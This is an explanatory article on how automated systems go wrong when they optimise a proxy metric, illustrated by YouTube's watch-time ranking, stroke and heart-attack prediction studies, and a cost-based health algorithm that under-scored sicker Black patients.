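# Moral hazard and error when automated systems optimise a single proxy metric

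## What a proxy metric is, and what moral hazard and error mean

A proxy metric is a number that stands in for something people want but cannot easily measure. A video site uses minutes watched to stand for enjoyment, and a school district uses pupils' test-score gains to stand for good teaching. Many automated systems, including most machine-learning systems, work by predicting or raising one such number, so their usefulness depends on how closely it follows what people want. Systematic error occurs when the number departs from that goal in a regular pattern. Moral hazard occurs when people exploit or neglect the gap because somebody else bears the consequences. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) discusses the two ideas together in the context of medicine, though both are much older than machine learning.

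### Watch time and satisfaction

In 2012 YouTube explained a change to its search results and suggested videos in a blog post, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The site had previously favoured videos that drew many views, but a view only required a click, so the ranking rewarded eye-catching thumbnails even on videos that people opened and then abandoned. The new ranking favoured videos that lengthened a person's whole session on the site. YouTube argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and added that longer viewing would give its partners more chances to earn revenue.

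This arrangement has four parts that are easy to confuse. The goal is what the people running or affected by the system want. YouTube lists two goals on a help page: helping viewers find videos they want to watch, and long-term viewer satisfaction. The proxy is the measurable quantity that replaces the goal, here watch time. The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as the minutes the site logged a viewer as watching after opening a particular video. The decision is what a person or a program does with the model's score, such as choosing and ordering the videos on the home page. A label can misstate even the proxy, because a video playing to an empty room adds minutes to the label although nobody is watching. This problem is separate from whether the proxy suits the goal.

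YouTube later changed both the proxy and the label while keeping much the same goal. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, an undated company post, concedes that some watch time is worth less than the rest, and gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so engineers trained a model on the answers they had to predict everyone else's. They kept some answers out of the training data to check the predictions, but this check can't show whether viewers who give a video five stars tonight will still think the evening was well spent next month.

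The same post raises a harder problem, which is that there may be more than one goal. A viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. For this reason, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, split choosing a metric into two steps. Someone must first decide which meaning of a broad concept fits the setting, and only then turn that meaning into a number. Satisfaction could mean pleasure in the moment or the absence of later regret, and watch time measures pleasure in the moment much better. They also point out that getting reliable numbers is different from measuring the right thing, and the way machine learning works makes the two easy to confuse.

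### How a model learns its label

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote a standard definition of machine learning, in which a program learns from experience if its performance at some task, on some numerical measure, improves with that experience. In the common case, engineers collect past cases, each with inputs (what the system will know when it decides) and a label. They choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The program computes a prediction for each case, compares it with the label, and adds up the penalties for errors into a single number, called the cost. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the cost, and repeats the process many times. Finally, the engineers run the fitted model on cases they had set aside and report how close its predictions come to the labels.

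People choose, for example, how heavily to penalise a false alarm relative to a missed case, or one large mistake relative to many moderate ones. But the goal enters the procedure only through the label.

A little notation shows why high accuracy on the label cannot reveal the gap. Suppose the goal could be measured on the same scale as the label. For a case with inputs x, write

Y = G + b(x) + e

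where Y is the label, G is the goal, b(x) is the average gap between label and goal among cases with those inputs, and e is whatever is left over, which averages to zero. The term b(x) is the systematic error and e is random noise. With enough data and a penalty on squared mistakes, a flexible model comes to predict the average of Y for each x, which is the average of G plus b(x). The test cases carry the same b(x) in their labels. A model can therefore score as well as any model could on the test and still be wrong about the goal by b(x) every time. Collecting more data helps with the noise, because the leftovers cancel, and does nothing about b(x).

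Suppose a viewer later judges that a language lesson and a run of late-night clips were each worth ten minutes of his time. He watched the lesson for ten minutes but the clips for twenty-five, because each new clip started automatically. A model that predicts these watch times exactly matches its label, yet it ranks the clips first every night. If autoplay had added fifteen minutes to both, they would have tied, so errors in the proxy harm a ranking only when they vary with the kind of item.

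Calibration is a second common check on a model. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the recorded frequencies: among all the cases to which it gives a 70% chance, about 70% have the outcome. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s for every s, where Y is the label. A hospital that acts on every risk above 10% needs a predicted risk of 10% to match the actual frequency. A calibrated model can still be uninformative, since one that gives everyone the overall average is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two people apart. A model can also be calibrated over a whole population while its predictions are too high for one group and too low for another. Like the first check, calibration tests the model only against the label. If YouTube's survey model gives a set of videos an 80% chance of four or five stars, and 80% of the withheld answers are four or five stars, it is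 calibrated to survey answers among people who answer surveys.

In medicine, an accurate prediction of how much care people use is a biased prediction of their health, as the economist Mullainathan noted in lecture slides from 2021. Obermeyer argued in a 2023 slide deck, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, that the first thing to find out about a medical model is which variable it predicts. He warned that if the label is a human judgment, the model will copy the errors in that judgment and spread them at scale. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also observed that health data measure both the outcome (y) and the inputs (x) imperfectly, and that a model fitted to such data can magnify existing mistakes as well as reproduce them. Their main example was a model of stroke risk.

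### Moral hazard

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. British fire and life offices in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries had to judge both physical hazard, such as the construction of a building, and moral hazard, meaning the character and likely conduct of the person buying the policy. Pearson (2011), in *Moral Hazard and the Assessment of Insurance Risk in Eighteenth-and Early-Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes their methods as imperfect. Trade had grown beyond the people whose reputations an insurer could know, and the offices had to do business with strangers.

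Economists later dropped most of the reference to character. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* defines moral hazard as a situation in which a person has little or no economic incentive to guard against a risk, because the consequences will fall on someone else. Usually, the party who bears the cost also cannot fully see what the other is doing, or it would write the required care into the contract. An insurer can see that there was a fire, for example, but not that somebody left a candle burning. In its general form, moral hazard means acting with less care, or in a distorted way, because someone else bears part of the cost and cannot fully see the action. It does not require dishonesty, since a policyholder may put off replacing old wiring without ever thinking about the insurer.

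Systematic error does not require such an incentive. A thermometer may always read two degrees high, and a doctor may sincerely underestimate the risk of heart attack in younger women. The distinction matters because better measurement can correct an honest error, but people who gain from a gap may open a new one after someone closes the old one.

Moral hazard can enter an automated system through the behaviour recorded in its training data. American doctors often earn more by doing more, and an insured patient pays only part of the bill, so medical records contain tests that neither would have chosen at full price. A model trained to imitate those records will learn to order the same tests. However, the records do not show why a doctor ordered a test. *Are We Over-Testing?*, a study of doctors' testing decisions, considers two possible causes of low-value care, the private gain from extra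 tests and doctors' errors in judging who is at risk. Mullainathan also stressed in his slides that doctors test too little as well as too much. A simple payment incentive cannot explain the tests they fail to order.

The people a system scores can also game it, which means raising the proxy by means that do not advance the goal. YouTube reported in 2012 that, within months of its switch to watch time, some creators were shortening their videos in the hope of a higher retention rate and others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. A creator who pads a video earns whatever the extra minutes bring, while the viewer loses the time and the site records only the minutes. YouTube told both groups that their tactics might backfire, since it was rewarding longer sessions and not any particular length of video. The episode is good evidence that people react quickly to what they believe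 a metric rewards, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

Those who choose, deploy or supervise a system may also benefit from decisions that harm other people. A firm that ranks videos by watch time gains from every extra minute, including those the viewer regrets. A hospital clerk who accepts a risk score saves an hour and avoids an argument, but a patient whose score is too low suffers the consequences. This kind of moral hazard is the hardest to establish, because the same choice may come from an honest belief that the proxy is good enough. YouTube's conduct can be read either way. By its own account, views fell by 20% immediately when it introduced watch time, and it went ahead anyway. That counts against the idea that it simply kept whichever metric made it look good. But it also expected to make money from watch time.

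### A short history of the idea

Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995) updated his 1975 essay, which managers still cite. His premise was that most organisms try to find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or appear to do them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. An organisation that hopes for teamwork but pays for individual results should therefore expect individual results. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply from the field of accounting, objects that later research had reduced Kerr's "reward system" to incentive pay alone, as if measuring and paying for a behaviour were enough to get it.

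Also in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart described a similar failure in monetary policy. According to Thomas and Uminsky, central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had long moved with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once the banks used it to set policy. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is broader than the monetary history behind it, in which the relationship broke down in most cases but not all, and it covers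 several different mechanisms.

Thomas and Uminsky argue that Goodhart's law applies especially strongly to machine learning, because training a model means minimising a loss function, which makes the measure the target by definition. This seems too broad, since fitting a model to past rainfall does not make rain gauges less reliable. The link between proxy and goal weakens when somebody acts on the predictions, either because people respond or because the system keeps choosing cases unlike those in its training data. The argument is therefore much stronger for a recommender, which picks what people see and then learns from what they do, than for a forecast that nobody acts on.

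Their 2020 paper grew out of Thomas's 2019 blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*. It reviews cases from medicine, schools, banking and online media to support four claims. Nearly all the cases are failures, so the review can show how metrics go wrong but not how often they do.

Any metric is, almost by definition, only a proxy for what people care about. Arrests are a proxy for crime, for example, and clicks are a proxy for preferences. How large the gap is in a given use is an open question, and it varies a great deal. Deaths after an operation come much closer to what patients care about than clicks do to what users prefer.

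Thomas and Uminsky also say that people can and will game metrics, and that this is almost inevitable when a metric has too much power. Their examples include hospital waiting times in England, altered test answers in American schools, and markets in fake reviews. A fair test of the claim would need to include high-stakes metrics that people did not game.

Another claim is that metrics overemphasise the short term. A site can count clicks within the hour, but no log records how an investigative article may change a reader's understanding over years. The claim is about the metrics people tend to choose, and a firm willing to wait could choose longer-term ones.

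The last claim is that many online metrics record behaviour in highly addictive settings, so they show what people do under pressure rather than what they would prefer elsewhere. The most systematic evidence in the review is a 2019 survey of about 11,000 shopping websites. It found 1,818 instances of "dark patterns" (designs that obstruct or mislead users) on 1,254 of the sites (11.1%), and popular sites were more likely to have them. The survey covered manipulation in online shops, so it doesn't show how far habit or compulsion affects how long people spend on a video feed.

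## When the record is not the event: predicting stroke and heart attack

### A stroke model that picked out heavy users of care

A stroke occurs when part of the brain loses its blood supply. If a hospital could tell which of its emergency patients were likely to have one soon, it could scan them early or start preventive treatment. In their 2017 paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a simple model to predict this. They listed each emergency patient's diagnoses from the year before the visit, then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives every diagnosis a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability. The label was a later diagnosis of stroke in the patient's record.

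Several of the top predictors, including accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colonoscopy and sinusitis, made little sense as risk factors for stroke. All four usually enter a medical record only if the patient seeks care, and many people wait for blocked sinuses to clear or skip a colonoscopy. Thomas and Uminsky conclude that the model was largely separating people who use health care from people who don't.

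Seeing doctors often makes a person more likely to have both a breast lump and a stroke on record. A list of predictors can't show how much of the association this explains, and some of it could reflect real risk, because heavy users of care tend to be sicker. But the list does raise a doubt, which no accuracy score could have raised, about whether the model predicts strokes or only the recording of them.

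### The label as a product

The data did not record strokes as such. They recorded people who had a stroke code on their chart, and a stroke has to pass through several steps to get there. The person has to seek care, a doctor has to order the right test, and someone has to enter the diagnosis. The chance of a positive label is therefore a product:

P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(seeks care) × P(tested) × P(coded)

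Each probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it. The formula leaves out false diagnoses, which would need a separate term.

The last three factors differ from person to person, so they can change the ranking instead of shrinking all the predictions by the same proportion. Thomas and Uminsky point out that seeking care depends on whether people have insurance, can afford their share of the bill, and can get time off work or find childcare.

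Doctors also test some patients less often than others. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that doctors in Florida were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *ER Doctors Commonly Miss More Strokes Among Women* (2014) describes a study of 187,188 patients at 1,016 hospitals. Up to 12.7% of people admitted for a stroke had visited an emergency department in the previous 30 days and gone home with what may have been a wrong diagnosis. Many had complained of dizziness or headaches. Some of those earlier visits may have been unrelated to the stroke, so 12.7% is an upper figure for this group, but the researchers could count only patients who came back.

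Diagnostic coding depends partly on money. *Economic Evidence on Cost Sharing and Alternative Insurance Designs*, a systematic review, cites a study that attributed heavy coding in American insurance claims to high fees, frequent contact with patients and plentiful test results.

A worked example shows what these differences can do to a ranking. Patient A has no insurance and rarely sees a doctor. Her true risk of stroke is 4%, but if she has one there is only a 40% chance that it will end up on her record. Patient B is well insured and sees several doctors a year. His true risk is 2%, and the chance of a record is 90%. The recorded rates are:

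- Patient A: 4% × 40% = 1.6%
- Patient B: 2% × 90% = 1.8%

A model that predicts the records perfectly will rank B above A, although A is twice as likely to have a stroke. The order reverses because a stroke in B is 2.25 times as likely to be recorded, which outweighs A's doubled risk. In the notation Y = G + b(x) + e, the systematic error b is −2.4 percentage points for A and −0.2 for B. Among 10,000 people like A there would be 400 strokes, 160 of them recorded, compared with 200 strokes, 180 of them recorded, among 10,000 people like B. If a hospital could screen only one of these groups and relied on the model, it would choose B, the group with half as many strokes.

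A model can automate moral hazard. Insurance encourages extra visits, which make patients' illnesses more likely to be recorded. The model then gives these patients higher scores, and the hospital offers them still more care at the insurer's expense. This happens more directly when a hospital uses predicted spending to decide who needs help. The process can also reinforce itself. If extra screening raised B's chance of a record from 90% to 95%, his recorded rate would rise to 1.9%, and the next model would put him further ahead of A.

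Doctors' errors also affect the labels. When a doctor mistakes a stroke for an inner-ear infection and nobody corrects the diagnosis, the patient's label is "no stroke". A model trained on enough such cases will give dizzy patients low risk scores, repeating the original mistake to doctors who consult it.

### Errors in the inputs

An input, like a label, results from a chain of decisions, even when it records something presumably real, such as the breast lump on the chart. A model can go wrong when its inputs and its label depend on the same chain.

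Suppose that in a large group of women, 10% have a benign breast lump and 3% will have a stroke, and that the two are unrelated. Half the women see doctors often, and 90% of their lumps and strokes get recorded. The other half rarely go, and only 40% of theirs get recorded. Women with a recorded lump are then mostly frequent visitors (9 out of every 13), and 2.24% of them will have a recorded stroke, compared with 1.93% of women with no recorded lump. So a recorded lump predicts a recorded stroke even though the conditions are unrelated. Better measurement of strokes alone would remove this false link, but a blank chart could still mean either that a woman is healthy or that she never goes to the doctor.

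Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much of the information in medical records comes from doctors' decisions. Using data on 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, they tested how well each of 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival after adjusting for age, sex and race. An order usually went with a higher chance of death, but for 22 tests, including some typical of routine check-ups, it went with a lower one. For 118 of the 174 tests where they compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

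Their white blood cell example shows why. Patients with a normal count from a test at 4 a.m. had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 p.m. had higher survival rates even when the count was abnormal, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors don't usually order blood tests at 4 a.m. unless they are worried about a patient, so the time of a test is also evidence of how worried they were.

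Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat such effects as noise, because they contain information that can improve a prediction if a model accounts for them. That seems right for their outcome, since records capture deaths much more reliably than strokes. They also deliberately used very simple models with one kind of test at a time, so their results don't show that timing would matter as much in a model that used the whole chart. The risk is greater when a hospital uses a model to decide whom to test, because its predictions partly reflect what doctors already suspected and are least useful for patients nobody was worried about.

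### Selective labels in the emergency room

The stroke model treated a missing diagnosis as a "no". Its makers could instead have trained it only on patients who had received a proper test. That would avoid many false negatives, but it creates a problem called selective labels, where outcomes are recorded only for cases selected by an earlier decision. Doctors choose whom to test partly based on things that never enter the data, such as how ill a person looks, so an untested patient may differ from a tested one with the same chart.

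Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) faced this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of heart attacks published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022. They asked whether emergency doctors were testing the right people for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. Some patients first have a cheaper stress test, for example on a treadmill. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and can damage an artery or the kidneys, but a missed blockage can kill.

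The data covered 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 people to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The sample excluded people aged 80 or over and those already too ill to benefit from treatment. Doctors ordered one of the two tests in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then had a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. The researchers labelled a test positive if the patient then had either treatment. They trained a model on most of the patients, using 16,405 facts available at the start of each visit, and examined its predictions on the rest.

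Over-testing was easier to measure than under-testing, because tested patients have results. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which many health systems would accept, but in the lowest-risk fifth they cost $1,352,466. If doctors had skipped every test with a predicted cost above $150,000 per year of life saved, they would have dropped 62% of the tests.

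The model also disagreed with doctors in the other direction, as doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group. Doctors had often been right to send people home, so the rest should not simply be counted as missed cases. The model could not learn this from the tested patients it was trained on. The held-out data contained 266 positive tests, and there would have been 2,738 more if the model had been right about the high-risk patients whom doctors did not test. For some patients, the researchers also had the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that the doctor had seen but the main model had not. Adding it lowered the predicted risk of every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

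### How the researchers judged the untested

Testing a random sample of the patients whom doctors would normally pass over would have supplied the missing labels, and researchers have tried a version of this in hiring. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had no such experiment, so they looked at what happened to the untested patients. They counted the deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of a blockage that occurred within 30 days. Standard clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, so testing everybody would make no sense. In the two highest-risk groups it was 8.26%. Although these groups contained fewer than 1% of the untested patients, their high event rate is the strongest sign in the data that doctors were missing high-risk patients.

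Doctors might still have recognised the danger and decided that a patient was too frail for treatment. The researchers checked this by looking at who had received two cheap tests that doctors give to almost anyone with a suspected heart problem: an ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from dying heart muscle. A doctor who suspected a blockage would want these results even for a patient who could not have a stent. Among untested patients in the highest-risk quarter, the event rate was 4.3% for those without an ECG and 6.6% for those without a troponin result. Both rates are lower than the 7.5% for all untested patients in that quarter, so doctors did have some information that the model lacked, but both are still well above 2%.

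A bad outcome does not prove that a test would have prevented it. *Early death after discharge from emergency departments* (Obermeyer and Cohn, 2017) found that a substantial number of older Americans die soon after an emergency department sends them home, with no life-limiting illness on record, but left open whether those deaths were preventable. The heart-attack study addresses this question by comparing patients who arrived at similar hours on the same day of the week but met different triage teams. Some teams sent more patients towards testing than others, and which team a patient met depended on when she arrived. On average, patients on high-testing shifts did no better. In the highest-risk fifth, however, deaths within a year were about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of roughly a third.

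How much doctors under-test is much less certain than whether they do. Under the paper's most cautious assumptions, doctors should add tests equal to 15.6% of those they already do. Under looser assumptions, the figure is 99.5%.

### Behavioural hazard

Health economists have usually explained wasteful testing by moral hazard, in which doctors earn money or legal protection from doing more. *Are We Over-Testing?*, an early draft of the heart-attack study, observes that this view helped shape a new Medicare payment scheme in the Affordable Care Act. It also points out that the view assumes doctors predict risk correctly and merely act on it too readily.

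A short calculation shows what follows from that assumption. Let b be a patient's true probability of a blockage. A test costs c, gives a positive result for a share q of patients with a blockage and a share p of those without, and leads to treatment costing s whenever it is positive. Treating a real blockage is worth τ. The expected gain from testing is

bqτ − [p + b(q − p)]s − c

and it is positive when b is above

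t = (c + ps) / (qτ − s(q − p)).

A doctor who gains ν from each test behaves as if the test cost c − ν, which lowers her threshold t for testing. If t is 2% and the private gain lowers it to 1%, she will needlessly test a patient whose risk is 1.5%, but she will still test one whose risk is 5%. She would leave the second patient untested only if she believed the risk was much lower than it is. If doctors judge risk correctly and share one threshold, they can test too many people or too few, but not both.

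The heart-attack study found both, along with signs of how the misjudgements arise. A simple model with 49 variables predicted doctors' decisions best, while the best comparable model of actual risk used 224. Doctors gave roughly appropriate weight to most of the facts they used, but seemed to ignore many minor ones that matter in combination. They also gave too much weight to textbook symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than others with the same predicted risk. Obermeyer notes in his slides that missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim, so doctors have strong reasons of their own to avoid them.

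In *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2015) use the term "behavioural hazard" for misuse of care that results from mistakes. They developed it for patients, who neglect valuable care even when it costs them little and buy some useless care even at full price. A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, also titled *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance*, gives the example of pregnant women who do not use free prenatal care. Under moral hazard alone, charging patients more makes their choices more efficient, because they give up the care they value least. Baicker and colleagues argue that if patients also make mistakes, higher charges may lead them to give up care they badly need. Mullainathan and Obermeyer extend the idea to doctors. In the first version of their heart-attack paper, they estimated that 42.8% of the possible gains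 from better testing would come from correcting under-use.

A policy that rewards doctors simply for testing less may reduce testing of high-risk patients as well as low-risk ones. Teams on low-testing shifts tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts, which is the saving a policymaker would want. But they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%. The comparison is only suggestive, because these teams were not responding to a change in pay. Doctors with more years of practice did better, testing less overall and matching their tests more closely to risk.

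### Objections to the heart-attack study

One objection is that the label, a stent, records a doctor's decision, and cardiologists may insert stents that patients don't need. The authors reply that unnecessary stents would make tests look more productive than they are, which would hide over-testing rather than exaggerate it. Their evidence of under-testing uses what later happened to patients, not stents, as the outcome. This answers the objection that the label produced the findings, but the model could still be a poor guide to some patients' risk. If cardiologists were reluctant to treat some kinds of patient, the model would learn to give those patients low scores, and the study could overlook their missed heart attacks.

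A different doubt about the shift comparison is that teams that test more may also give better care in other ways. The authors found that patients on different shifts were similar in age, sex, income and heart risk factors, with only a tiny difference in predicted risk. They also argue that generally better care should have helped lower-risk patients too, but those patients did no better. This is a reasonable answer, though a team especially alert to heart trouble might help high-risk patients through drugs or closer monitoring as well as tests. The comparison also provides no evidence about patients whom no team would have tested.

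Incentives could still produce both errors if they differed from patient to patient, for example if some insurers paid well for tests and others refused to pay for them. The simple threshold calculation does not rule this out. Differing incentives would not easily explain why doctors test so many people with chest pain at a given level of risk, but the authors call their evidence on the psychology of these errors suggestive.

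Most of the evidence comes from one hospital. The authors repeated part of the analysis using insurance claims for about 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the United States, and classed 52.6% of tests as unnecessary. They estimated that under-testing amounted to at least 17.9% of the number of tests performed. The claims contained no ECGs, laboratory results or arrival times, so the authors could not repeat the checks on what doctors had suspected or the comparison of shifts. The national figures for under-testing therefore depend much more on billing codes, the kind of record that distorted the stroke model's predictions.

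## When the wrong outcome is predicted accurately: medical cost in place of medical need

The stroke model's label was unreliable because many strokes were never recorded. A label can also be almost perfectly accurate and still be the wrong thing to predict. American insurers know exactly what each patient cost them last year, and many health systems use forecasts of next year's cost to decide who needs extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used forecast of this kind and found that it was accurate about cost but badly wrong about illness.

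### The programme and its score

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are too expensive to offer to everyone, so health systems buy software that ranks patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

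Outsiders can rarely examine commercial algorithms, but a large academic hospital gave the researchers the algorithm's scores, inputs and label, along with the patients' later health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. Its makers deliberately left out race. The label, which the algorithm was trained to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

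The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information to the patient's doctor and asked whether the programme would help. It did neither for patients below the 55th percentile.

### Calibrated on cost and biased on health

The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. In symbols, a score R shows no bias on an outcome Y if

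E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

at every level of R. When Y is cost, the algorithm roughly passes. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on who sees a doctor, as the stroke records did, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg), higher long-run blood sugar, and worse kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

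Both results can hold because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose that each illness adds $3,000 to a patient's annual bill and that Black patients cost $1,800 less at any level of illness. A White patient with three illnesses then costs $9,000. Black patients who cost $9,000 have 3.6 illnesses on average, since 3.6 × $3,000 − $1,800 = $9,000. A model that forecasts every bill perfectly gives all these patients the same score, although the Black patients are sicker on average.

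A comparison of simple averages would not have revealed this. Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores, because they were much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20.

The $1,801 gap shrinks to $1,144 when the comparison accounts for which illnesses patients have as well as how many. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of them got care late. Everybody had insurance, so it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, work and childcare, and to how patients and doctors interact. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.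 Their own data can't show how much each of these causes contributes to the gap.

### What the 46.5% figure measures

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation compared a White patient above the 97th-percentile cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. It repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick.

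The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance. It also swapped patients in only one direction, so a very sick White patient just below the cut-off stayed there. The figure therefore measures how large the disparity was at the cut-off, but it is a poor forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The researchers' next experiment gives a more realistic idea of that.

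### Three labels for the same patients

They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, again without race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients in the remaining third of the data whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

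| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and none did very badly on the others. But the Black share of the high-risk group nearly doubled between the first model and the last, reaching 26.7%, still well short of 46.5%. A manager comparing the models on accuracy might have thought the choice between them made little difference.

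Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, so they had a chance to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled (1.3% of the sample), 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors undid a small part of the bias. The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance, so the doctors may not have reduced the bias at all.

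The researchers approached the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and got the same result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, since little else had changed. When the paper appeared, the improved version was still only planned for a future round of development.

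Later analyses support the original finding. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) fitted two simple models to the original study's variables, one to predict cost and one to predict the number of chronic conditions. Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions reduced the gap by 0.47 of a condition, in a population that averaged 1.35. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) compared the same three labels using a measure of how readily a model learns from each group's data. Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed significantly under both cost labels but not under the chronic-conditions label. Differences remained among lower-risk patients even with the chronic-conditions label. These analyses do more to confirm the original calculation than to extend it to new places, so the manufacturer's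 national data remain the best evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital.

### The case for predicting cost

There were sensible reasons to predict cost. Insurers already hold the data, in consistent units, for everyone they cover. Health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure, and a simple count of chronic conditions gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one. Care-management programmes also exist partly to save money, and one could reasonably expect the largest savings among the patients with the largest future bills. This manufacturer was not unusual. In a review of the ten most widely used algorithms, the Society of Actuaries judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

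In his slides, Mullainathan calls the label the "proximal cause" of the bias and treats the choice of cost over health as a deeper question. Convenience is part of the answer, but the programme also aims to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The savings it can make are therefore in avoidable costs. The total-cost model captured 18.7% of these, less than the 21.5% captured by the model trained on them and barely more than the 18.2% captured by the chronic-conditions model. A hospital that cared only about saving money would have done better to predict avoidable costs, which would also have put more Black patients in the high-risk group. Total cost is still the right thing to predict for setting next year's budget.

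Practice has not changed much. According to Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes, typically offer care management to about 3% to 5% of members, usually chosen by scores that predict future cost or future use of hospitals and emergency departments. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that they found biased algorithms throughout the health system in their work with dozens of organisations. Organisations that seek this kind of help may not be typical, so their experience does not show how common the problem is.

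### Predicting A while hoping for B

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) generalise from this case in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, a title adapted from Kerr's essay on rewards. They argue that an algorithm trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, in health care and well beyond it. They also argue that this mechanism is distinct from the others that researchers have described and harder to detect.

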